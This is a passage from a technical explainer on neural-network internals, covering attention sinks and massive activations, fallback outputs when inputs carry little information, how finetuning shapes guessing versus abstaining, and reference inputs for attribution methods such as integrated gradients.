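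Two changes then reinforce each other during training. While the start token's value is small, attending to it does less harm than attending to any other token, so training raises its attention score. As its weight grows, any unhelpful content in its value damages the prediction more, so training shrinks that value further. Guo and colleagues observed both rising attention and shrinking values in training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an openly documented language model. When they replaced softmax in the small model with ReLU, which lets weights fall to zero independently, it learned the task without a sink.

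*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for a similar task. Any softmax model with low loss must form a strong sink wherever there is no trigger, whereas ReLU attention can solve the task with no weight on the first token. The result holds for that task and doesn't establish that a large language model needs sinks for ordinary text.

### Dormant on prose, active on code

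Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it attends to the sink and adds little, and active when it attends elsewhere and changes the output. They found many heads in Llama 2-7B that switch between the two depending on the kind of text. The clearest example, head 25 in layer 16, is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but barely affected its performance on Wikipedia text.

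Zero ablation therefore approximates fairly well what this head already does on Wikipedia. The mean over a mixture of articles and code would be a poor approximation, because it lies between the dormant and active outputs, and the head may seldom produce anything like it. Whether the head is more often dormant or active depends on the texts, so someone who only gave the model code would have little reason to call dormancy its default.

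### Massive activations

A sink has to attract attention whatever the rest of the text contains, so its key must be nearly the same every time. Many models achieve this with a few very large numbers in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest entry in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was around 2,000, while a typical one was 0.2. These massive activations always appeared in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They also varied little across 100 texts, over which the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

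Sun, Chen and colleagues then replaced the massive activations (at most four numbers in LLaMA2-7B) at the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | Accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
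| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The massive activations carry almost no information about the text, since the network performs just as well when they are replaced with their means, but it can't work without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe them as bias terms, which these models store in the activations of certain tokens.

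Normalisation explains how such numbers fix the key. Suppose the first token's vector has entries of 2,500 and −1,500 in the two special coordinates and about 0.2 everywhere else. Dividing by the vector's length, roughly 2,900, gives 0.86 and −0.51 in those coordinates and less than 0.0001 everywhere else. A different first token with the same two large entries gives nearly the same result, so later heads compute nearly the same key. If a researcher sets the large entries to zero, the small ones determine the normalised vector. The key then depends on which word comes first, and heads that would otherwise idle on that token may no longer attend to it.

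In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced where the large entries come from. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same matrix to it in every text. That matrix turns the token's vector towards a direction that one or two early layers amplify enormously, and layers near the end cancel the result. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when they came first.

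Attention sinks may not always require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. One version reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 42%, and perplexity stayed about the same. Something else must have kept the sink's key stable in the models they changed. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes, from experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, that the causal link between massive activations and sinks depends on the architecture. Bias terms can also contribute to sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that deleting the bias in GPT-2's queries alone drastically shrinks its sinks.

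### An idle head may still add something

The sinks discussed so far have values close to zero. In LLaMA2-7B, however, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to every later position and that this vector varies little between texts, so an idle head contributes a nearly constant vector.

Guo and colleagues' analysis gives one reason why a nonzero sink value can be useful. In the softmax example, the four ordinary tokens still leak 0.07 into the output. A sink value of about −0.073, with 93% of the weight, cancels this leak exactly. In their simplified model, the loss is lowest when the sink's value cancels the leak, up to a constant added equally to all logits, which changes no probability. The cancellation is exact only because the analysis assumes a fixed number of each kind of token, whereas in real text these numbers change with every word.

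### Giving heads an explicit way to do nothing

If softmax forces heads to improvise an off switch, designers can supply one. Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

The weights can now sum to less than one. As Xiao and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. To be idle, the head has to give every real token a negative score. Four tokens with a score of −4 together get 7% of the weight, the same as in the example with a sink.

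OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which each head learns its own extra term for the denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) writes this term as exp(s), where s is a learned number. If s = 4 and four tokens each score 0, the extra term gets 93% of the weight. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share before adding up the values and doesn't rescale the rest. This frees the first token for other purposes.

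Experiments suggest that heads use this option. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that in models with 124 million parameters and a learned term of this kind, the first token received only 0.5% of the attention given to real tokens. Its value also returned to about the same size as other tokens' values. In gpt-oss-20b, the extra term received between 34% and 48% of all attention.

But this term has no value vector, so an idle head that uses it can't add a constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss may still rely on massive activations at the first token for this reason. Two earlier experiments fit this idea. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, and the massive activations disappeared. Xiao and colleagues used 160-million-parameter models to compare Miller's formula with a learned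 token at the start of every text. The learned token was a sufficient sink on its own, while the model with Miller's formula still needed several of the first tokens.

Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged and scales down the head's output afterwards. In Qiu, Wang and colleagues' *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the gated output is

Y′ = Y × σ(xW)

where Y is the head's ordinary output, x is the vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.05 reduces an output of 1 to 0.05, wherever the head's attention went. The table shows several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters.

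| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each head's output, set by the current token | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| The same, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, set by the token they come from | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On each head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
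| On each head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The sink almost disappears only if each head has its own gate, the current token sets it, and it can close nearly completely. This is good evidence about what sinks do in ordinary models, because a gate with all three properties makes sinks unnecessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly found that, in their 7-billion-parameter models, gates that depended on the current internal state removed sinks and massive activations, while gates that depended only on the token's position or identity left strong sinks. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, two other gate designs kept a sink on the first token unless combined with the extra softmax term.

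Models can therefore learn to predict text without sinks, but removing sinks from a model that has learned to use them is riskier. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely eliminating them made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it.

### Rest for one head on one input

A dormant head resembles a resting system in that it contributes little except when a particular kind of input appears. But the head computes its scores afresh at every token rather than settling into dormancy over time, and it is dormant whenever no other token outscores the sink. The sink also depends on earlier layers, which have to prepare the first token's vector before later heads can use it.

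Dormancy is also a property of single heads rather than the whole network. When head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is dormant on a Wikipedia article, other heads and all the MLP layers are still active. Even if every head were dormant at once, the model's output would still depend on the text. In Guo and colleagues' one-layer model, the MLP layer still predicts the next character from the current one when the head is dormant, much as a transformer with no layers predicts "Obama" after "Barack".

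Deleting the attention sink from Llama-2-13B's memory, or zeroing two to four massive activations, makes the model's predictions useless, because the idle heads depend on the sink and these activations to stay idle. Removing the parts that look inactive therefore doesn't bring the network to rest either.

What a sink does provide is a reference value that the network itself produces, namely the head's output when all its weight is on the sink. Suppose that a head outputs 1.2 for a familiar name and idles at 0.2 for an unfamiliar one, and that the refusal score is

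r = 4 − 5 × (output of the head)

This gives −2 for a known name and 3 for an unknown one, as in the toy refusal circuit. Replacing the output with its idle value gives r = 3 for every name, whether the list contains mostly celebrities or mostly strangers. Zero ablation gives r = 4, which the circuit never produces by itself.

Nobody has shown that recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on such a head. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the "unknown" feature made later heads attend less to the name. Measuring how much of that attention moves to the first token would show whether those heads become idle.

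Even then, the idle value would not determine which output is the default. Another network might have a head that is active for unfamiliar names and idle for familiar ones, with a refusal score of 3 when active and −2 when idle. It would refuse and answer in the same cases as the first network, but setting its head to the idle value would make it answer every question.

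## What networks output when the input tells them little

A researcher can also look for a default without removing anything from the network, by giving it inputs that carry less and less usable information and recording how its outputs change. If the outputs drift towards the same value whatever the original input was, that value is a fallback, and the researcher can measure how close the network comes to it.

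### The best guess without an input

Suppose a network had to give the same output c for every input. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L, its best choice would be the c that minimises

(L(c, y₁) + L(c, y₂) + … + L(c, y_N)) / N

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the output a network gives when its input carries little information the optimal constant solution. Its form depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each label in the training data, so a network trained on 70% refusals and 30% answers would refuse with probability 70%. With squared error it is the average label, so an age estimator trained on people aged 20, 30 and 70 would output 40. With a Gaussian loss, the network outputs both an estimate and a standard deviation, which in this example would be 40 and about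 22.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses a similar idea, but their constant replaces one component and has to reproduce the model's own predictions. The optimal constant solution replaces the whole output and depends only on the labels and the loss, so one can compute it without examining the network's internals.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues proposed that outputs approach this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They trained image networks and a small language model on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar material, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of objects that appeared only as photographs in training, and skin images from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data and averaging the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A score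 of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. With all three losses, the outputs moved closer to the constant as the score rose.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have brought the outputs closer to the constant. On CIFAR-10, the constant is 10% for each class, which any classifier would approach if its logits merely shrank. Kang, Setlur and colleagues answer this second objection with the networks trained on the Gaussian loss, whose predicted spread grew as the pictures became stranger. A general shrinking of outputs would have reduced that spread.

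### Shrinking signals and accumulated constants

The proposed explanation is that, after training, a layer's weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those that training inputs produce. On this account, an input unlike the training data produces vectors that lie partly outside these directions, so multiplying them by the matrix gives a smaller result. This loss compounds from layer to layer until little of the input remains and the biases largely determine the output.

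To see what the biases produce on their own, Kang, Setlur and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, kept that layer's bias and ran the remaining layers. They call the resulting output the accumulation of model constants. In their networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

In an invented example, a refusal score is r = s + 0.85, where s is the signal from the input and 0.85 is the accumulated constant. With no signal, the refusal probability is 70%. A familiar name with s = −4 gives a refusal probability of 4%, and a clearly unfamiliar one with s = 4 gives 99%. If distortion shrinks these signals to −0.2 and 0.2, the probabilities become 66% and 74%, and the two names are almost indistinguishable.

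Setting s to zero is a zero ablation, but strange inputs already push the signal towards zero, so zero is easier to justify as the reference value here than for most components. The accumulated constant is also a single number per output, unlike the bias part of a ReLU network's output, which changes with the input.

The accumulated constant may not equal the optimal one. For a simplified ReLU network with one bias at the end, Kang, Setlur and colleagues prove that training sets this bias according to the labels of the hardest examples, which the network classifies by the smallest margin. If 70% of all examples were refusals but the hardest ones were evenly split, the bias would be zero and the network would fall back to even odds.

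Experiments on the course of training suggest why the match is often good anyway. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first learn to give the average label for every input and only later learn to distinguish inputs. They proved this for linear networks with bias terms and observed it in convolutional image networks. A bias affects the output for every example, so whatever the labels have in common changes it faster than any distinction between inputs changes the other weights. People who learned the same classification task over three days showed a similar early pattern. The pattern can also occur without bias terms, because inputs that resemble one another have a shared part that can have the same effect. In a chat model, the chat format is such a shared part.

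### Inputs that push outputs away from the constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues report two exceptions. One is adversarial images, which are altered slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. A digit classifier's outputs were further from the constant for these images than for ordinary digits, and its internal signals were larger at every layer.

The other exception is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its outputs towards the constant, as predicted, but adding impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels over the picture, moved them away from it, towards older ages. Both distortions make a face harder for a person to read, but the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture, which the noise adds, with wrinkles.

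Networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs often show no such fallback. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The best constant over that range is the average of x², which is 3. Far outside the range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line, and a network with GELU units gave about 1,100 at x = 200. A network with sigmoid units, whose activations are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so a network can settle on a constant far from the best one. Rocha and colleagues attribute the opposite results of Kang, Setlur and colleagues to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and softmax outputs, all of which language models have.

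### Word frequency as a fallback

For a model that predicts the next token, the optimal constant solution is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that language models predict from these frequencies early in training, then from pairs of neighbouring tokens, and only later from more of the context. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) reports that models do not learn on their own to store the frequencies in the final layer's bias.

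Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found them in the final matrix instead. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, there is one direction d for which the final matrix and softmax turn d into approximately the token frequencies. One can split the last internal vector on any prompt into λd and a remainder at right angles to d. The probability of a token is then proportional to

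(frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

Suppose one token is 1,000 times as common as another. Its frequency multiplies its odds against the rarer token by 1,000 when λ = 1 and by about 32 when λ = 0.5, and has no effect when λ = 0. So λ measures how much the model relies on its fallback at each token.

On 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, so the length of the text did not cause the fall. When they spliced two articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Among short prompts of similar length, it was higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the".

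Larger models generally had a lower λ late in a passage, and in Llama 3.1 70B it fell below zero, which puts common tokens at a disadvantage. The fallback also affects answers. Reducing λ to 65% of its value in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct removed about a seventh of its errors on school mathematics problems, while changes of the same size in a random direction only made performance worse. All nine models improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant in only two.

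A language model's fallback depends on more than word frequency. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plain-text guess at the invented Michael Batkin's sport was the rare word "pickleball". The prompt didn't indicate which sport, but it made clear that a sport came next. Liu and colleagues speculate that models have a hierarchy of such fallbacks, some specific to a type of token. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as fallbacks too, with larger models showing the more complex ones.

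### How finetuning sets the fallback

An assistant that meets an unfamiliar question can guess or admit ignorance. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the choice depends on the finetuning questions that the model could not already answer, which are a small part of the training data. Pretraining leaves associations that lead the model to the right answer for familiar questions. Without such associations, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The paper calls the result a "blind guess", the constant that minimises the same average loss as before, but only over the unfamiliar examples.

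The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. They first measured how familiar each question was to the pretrained model. For finetuning, an MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model assigned the right answer a probability below about 70%, and a TriviaQA question did if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. The finetuned models differed only in how the training treated particular questions.

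| Test | Treatment of unfamiliar questions in finetuning | Output as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Target answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Approaches 25% for each letter |
| MMLU | Target answers half B and half C | Approaches 50% B and 50% C |
| TriviaQA | True answers | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
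| Both, with rewards | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | More and more guesses |
| Both, with rewards | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | More and more abstentions |

The second row distinguishes this proposal from the original one. Half of the MMLU training examples were familiar, and their answers were spread evenly across the four options. The optimal constant for the whole finetuning set was therefore 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D. For the unfamiliar examples alone, it was 50% each for B and C.

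In TriviaQA, a model learns to decline unfamiliar questions more often only if the "I don't know" labels are attached to questions it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested this by training another model on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but attaching them to randomly chosen questions. This model also declined some questions, but no more often when they were unfamiliar, so the number of "I don't know" examples doesn't explain the effect by itself.

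In the reward experiment, changing the reward for abstaining is enough to reverse the fallback. A random guess among four letters earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, so a network with no information does better to guess when abstaining earns −3 and to abstain when abstaining earns 0. The best choice switches at −1.75. In a similar case from the earlier image experiments, Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the optimal constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. These networks abstained more as the pictures became stranger, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

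Reward models also have fallbacks. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it scored unfamiliar answers as correct. Kang, Wallace and colleagues then built a reward model whose unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores and used it to train a model that writes biographies. In those biographies, 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% after training with an ordinary reward model and 47% after plain finetuning.

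This account would explain why Haiku guesses in plain text but declines to answer in a chat, if its finetuning paired unfamiliar questions with admissions of ignorance. However, the experiments finetuned one fairly small model on a single task at a time, and an assistant trained on thousands of kinds of request may not have one fallback for all of them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned in one domain often fails to carry over to others, and that further finetuning can weaken it.

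### Errors that refusal training misses

The blind guess applies to questions that look unfamiliar to the model, but a model can also be wrong about a familiar name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate these two kinds of error in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association with Obama. If it gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, the name has almost no effect on the answer. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the prediction changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

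They then finetuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, relabelled as refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new questions that had led to errors of that same kind.

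Internal measurements suggest a reason. For unassociated errors, attention carried less information from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The internal vectors there stayed similar across prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the prompts' shared wording. The mechanism resembles the one in image networks, where constants increasingly determine the output as the signal weakens, but the signal weakened much less here, with vectors at the name at most about 5% shorter than for correct answers.

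Refusal as a fallback therefore works better for obscure names than for famous ones. Unassociated errors fell from 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects to 34% about the most popular, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14%. Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers looks like an associated error.

### Unanswerable questions and the decision to abstain

A model can also answer a question when its internal values indicate that the question has no answer. In a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear classifier that read the model's internal values at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27% of the answerable ones. The classifier's accuracy may partly reflect how the dataset was made, since the answerable questions came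 from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones were written separately. Some of the unanswerable questions also ask for opinions or predictions, so replying to them can be reasonable.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in their ten models. The margin in favour of answering was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. A small network trained on the separate contributions to this margin was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at choosing between answering and abstaining than the sign of the margin was. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model evidently loses some of the information about answerability when it adds the contributions together.

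Steering experiments indicate that abstaining has its own direction. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models abstained on 94% to 99% of answerable questions when pushed along such a direction, compared with 1% to 6% when pushed along random directions. A fifth model, Qwen 3.5, abstained 88% of the time but usually attempted an answer as well. Like the steering of Haiku's features, these experiments don't show how much the direction matters in ordinary use.

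None of this means that abstention is unrelated to what a model can answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a causal link and fits the probability of abstaining to

σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ turns any number into a probability. If confidence made no difference, β₁ would be zero. It is tempting to read β₀ as the model's default tendency to abstain, but like the constant in the toy circuit, it depends on where the scales of the other variables begin.

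### Which inputs count as uninformative

Measuring a fallback avoids the main difficulty of ablation because the network stays intact and responds to actual inputs. Ablation can give confusing results even when the components are well chosen. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they had classed as promoting an answer, far more decisions switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%).

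The researcher still has to choose the inputs, and the choice can affect the result. Blur and impulse noise gave opposite results on the same faces, and a shuffled article, a question about an invented athlete and a question with no answer are each uninformative in a different way. Studies also measure unfamiliarity differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues used a separate classifier that compares whole datasets, and its score can be high for a test set that is unusual only in a harmless way, such as one containing a single type of picture. Kang, Wallace and colleagues used the pretrained model's own success at answering. This is closer to what the model can do with a particular question, but researchers have to measure it again for every model.

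In the extended toy circuit r = 3A − 5K, this choice determines whether refusal is the fallback. A recognised name in a chat gives A = 1, K = 1 and r = −2, so the model answers. Misspelling the name more and more might shrink K while leaving the chat format, and so A, unchanged. Then r rises from −2 towards 3, and the model ends up refusing. Scrambling the whole prompt might instead shrink A and K by the same factor m, which gives r = −2m. This rises towards 0 but never passes it, so the model never refuses.

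## Reference inputs in attribution methods

Attribution methods divide a network's output among its causes. Each pixel in a photograph might get a share of the score for "goldfinch", or each token in a prompt a share of the logit for "Basketball". Most of these methods divide only the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input, which should contain nothing relevant. A researcher has to choose this reference input, just as an ablation requires choosing a replacement value.

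### Gradient times input

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the obvious share for the first input is w₁x₁. A network has no single weight for each input, but it does have a slope, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Replacing the weight with the slope gives the method called gradient times input:

share of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The formula for gradient-times-input contains no reference, but it always gives an input of zero a share of zero, so zero is the reference in practice. In a ReLU network, the shares add up to the input part of Srinivas and Fleuret's split of the output into input and bias parts, so they leave out the contribution of the biases.

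The method's main weakness is saturation. When a network already assigns "goldfinch" a probability near 1, small changes in the picture barely affect that output, so the slopes can be close to zero even for the pixels that matter most.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the slope at many points between a reference x′ and the input x:

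share of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

These shares, called integrated gradients, add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is called completeness. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. In practice, computing the slopes at 20 to 300 points usually brings the sum to within 5% of the correct value. A ReLU network without biases needs only one point if the reference is zero, because f(kx) = k·f(x) and the slopes are therefore constant along the line. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from their classifiers for this reason.

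Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the reference to the input, and this choice of path also affects the attributions. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the line. Another method switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they acknowledge that preferring one of these two results is somewhat subjective.

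The axioms do not determine the reference input x′. Completeness holds for every x′, so attributions that add up correctly are no evidence that x′ was a good choice.

### One score under three references

Suppose a model's score for naming a sport is f = xy, where x measures how familiar the name is and y measures how clearly the question asks for a sport. The score is a product because both have to be present. For a prompt with x = 4 and y = 2, the score is 8.

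| Method | Share of x | Share of y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

In the last row, x rises from 1 to 4 and y from 1 to 2. The slope for x is y, which averages 1.5 along the way, so x's share is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The slope for y is x, which averages 2.5, so y's share is 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. The shares add up to 7, which is the score of 8 minus the reference score of 1.

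Every share in the table is positive, so both inputs favour naming a sport under all three references. But their relative importance changes with the reference. Familiarity counts as much as the question's clarity when the reference is (0, 0), and three times as much when it is (0, 1).

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference whose output is near zero, so that the inputs' shares add up to roughly the output being explained. The references (0, 0) and (0, 1) both have an output of exactly zero, yet they produce different shares. The advice also suits a classifier with 1,000 classes better than a choice between two outputs. If a model can only refuse or answer, a reference where the probability of refusing is near zero has a probability of answering near one, so it is neutral for explaining refusals but far from it for explaining answers.

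### References for pictures

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require the reference to contain no signal. For pictures, they recommend a black image. They note that random noise would also qualify, but that black may show edges more cleanly. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) compared the black image with several other references, using the Inception V4 image classifier. The table lists their references and two more.

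| Reference | What it treats as absent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Brightness | Black parts of an object get no share |
| Most distant image, pixel by pixel | The picture's own values | It still contains much information about the picture |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail | Smooth areas get too little |
| Random noise | Any regular pattern | Pixels that match the noise by chance get no share |
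| Average of a dataset | Departures from the average | Pixels near the average get no share |
| Many sampled pictures | Whatever sets this picture apart from the sample | The result depends on the sample and needs more computation |
| Picture found by unlearning | Whatever the model stops using when it unlearns the picture | The reference remains close to the original picture |

The black image fails because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A black pixel has the same value as the reference, so its share is zero however steep the slope. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a killer whale whose black parts get no credit for the label "killer whale". A reference image of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

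They also describe a medical model that has learned to predict high risk when blood sugar is very low. If a patient's level is 0, an all-zero reference attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar, even though 0 is a real measurement here and would be fatal.

A reference meant to be uninformative can also carry information for a particular network. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) points out that networks trained on blurred or recoloured pictures may be just as confident about a blurred reference as about the original. When the paper tested a blurred reference on pictures that were already blurry, the attributions picked out no meaningful features. With a noisy reference, neighbouring pixels of the same object received very different shares of the attribution.

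### Averaging over many references

If one random reference gives patchy results, a researcher can draw many and average the shares. This is called expected gradients when the references come from a chosen distribution, often the training data. The shares then add up to

f(x) − (average of f over the references)

Averaging the attributions from several references can give a different result from using the average of those references as a single reference. In the example f = xy, x gets a share of 4 from both (0, 0) and (2, 2), while y gets 4 from the first and 0 from the second. The average shares are 4 for x and 2 for y, which sum to 6. Using the midpoint (1, 1) as the reference gives 4.5 for x and 2.5 for y, which sum to 7.

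When training images serve as the references, black pixels receive some of the attribution whenever the sampled images are not black in the same places. But the researcher now has to choose a distribution instead of a single image, as Sturmfels and colleagues concede. For a refusal score, the average output over a list of celebrities would differ from the average over a list of strangers, as it did with mean ablation.

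### A reference found by unlearning

Choi and colleagues derive the reference from the network itself. They first adjust the weights with one training step that raises the loss on the picture instead of lowering it. Then they search for a small change to the picture that makes the original network respond as the adjusted network does to the unchanged picture, and they use the changed picture as the reference.

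A classifier's confidence should rise steadily along the path from a featureless reference to the picture. The rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.97 with this reference and 0.69 with ordinary integrated gradients for ResNet-18, and 0.95 and 0.28 for an EfficientNet. The attributions were also harder to manipulate. After a tiny change to the picture designed to disrupt them, 37.3% of ResNet-18's 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, compared with 20.0% for ordinary integrated gradients.

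Confidence rises steadily partly because the method searches for a nearby picture with lower confidence. The search also resembles a procedure that Sundararajan and colleagues warn about, in which a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture can bring a class score to zero without removing what the picture shows. The shares may then reflect the reference's peculiarities. Choi and colleagues answer that their references visibly mask the features the network uses. Because every picture gets its own reference, the method does not supply one output that could serve as the network's default.

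### Testing one reference with another

It's hard to establish which reference is best, and judging by how the explanations look can mislead. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the right answer. A simple edge detector produced the more convincing explanation because it outlined the digit, even though the network relied mainly on the corner.

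Sturmfels and colleagues also used 1,000 pictures to measure how fast the correct class's score fell as they removed the pixels rated most important under each reference. Removing a pixel requires a replacement value, so the test itself depends on a choice of reference. Training data and uniform noise generally did best, but the blurred reference did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring them. They conclude without naming a best reference.

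### References for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, though they acknowledge that no valid text corresponds to it. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no recognisable pattern in the resulting attributions and suggests that zero is unsuitable for word embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists as alternatives the average embedding, which generally matches no word either, and the tokens for unknown or masked words.

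*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the padding token, which fills up short texts to a fixed length, as the usual reference input. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the padding token's embedding is untrained and may lie close to some words and far from others. It prefers the mask token, which models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but raises the opposite concern about padding, that training may change its embedding.

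The same paper measured a model's output on texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. With one token, it was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding, so even the mask is close to neutral only in longer texts.

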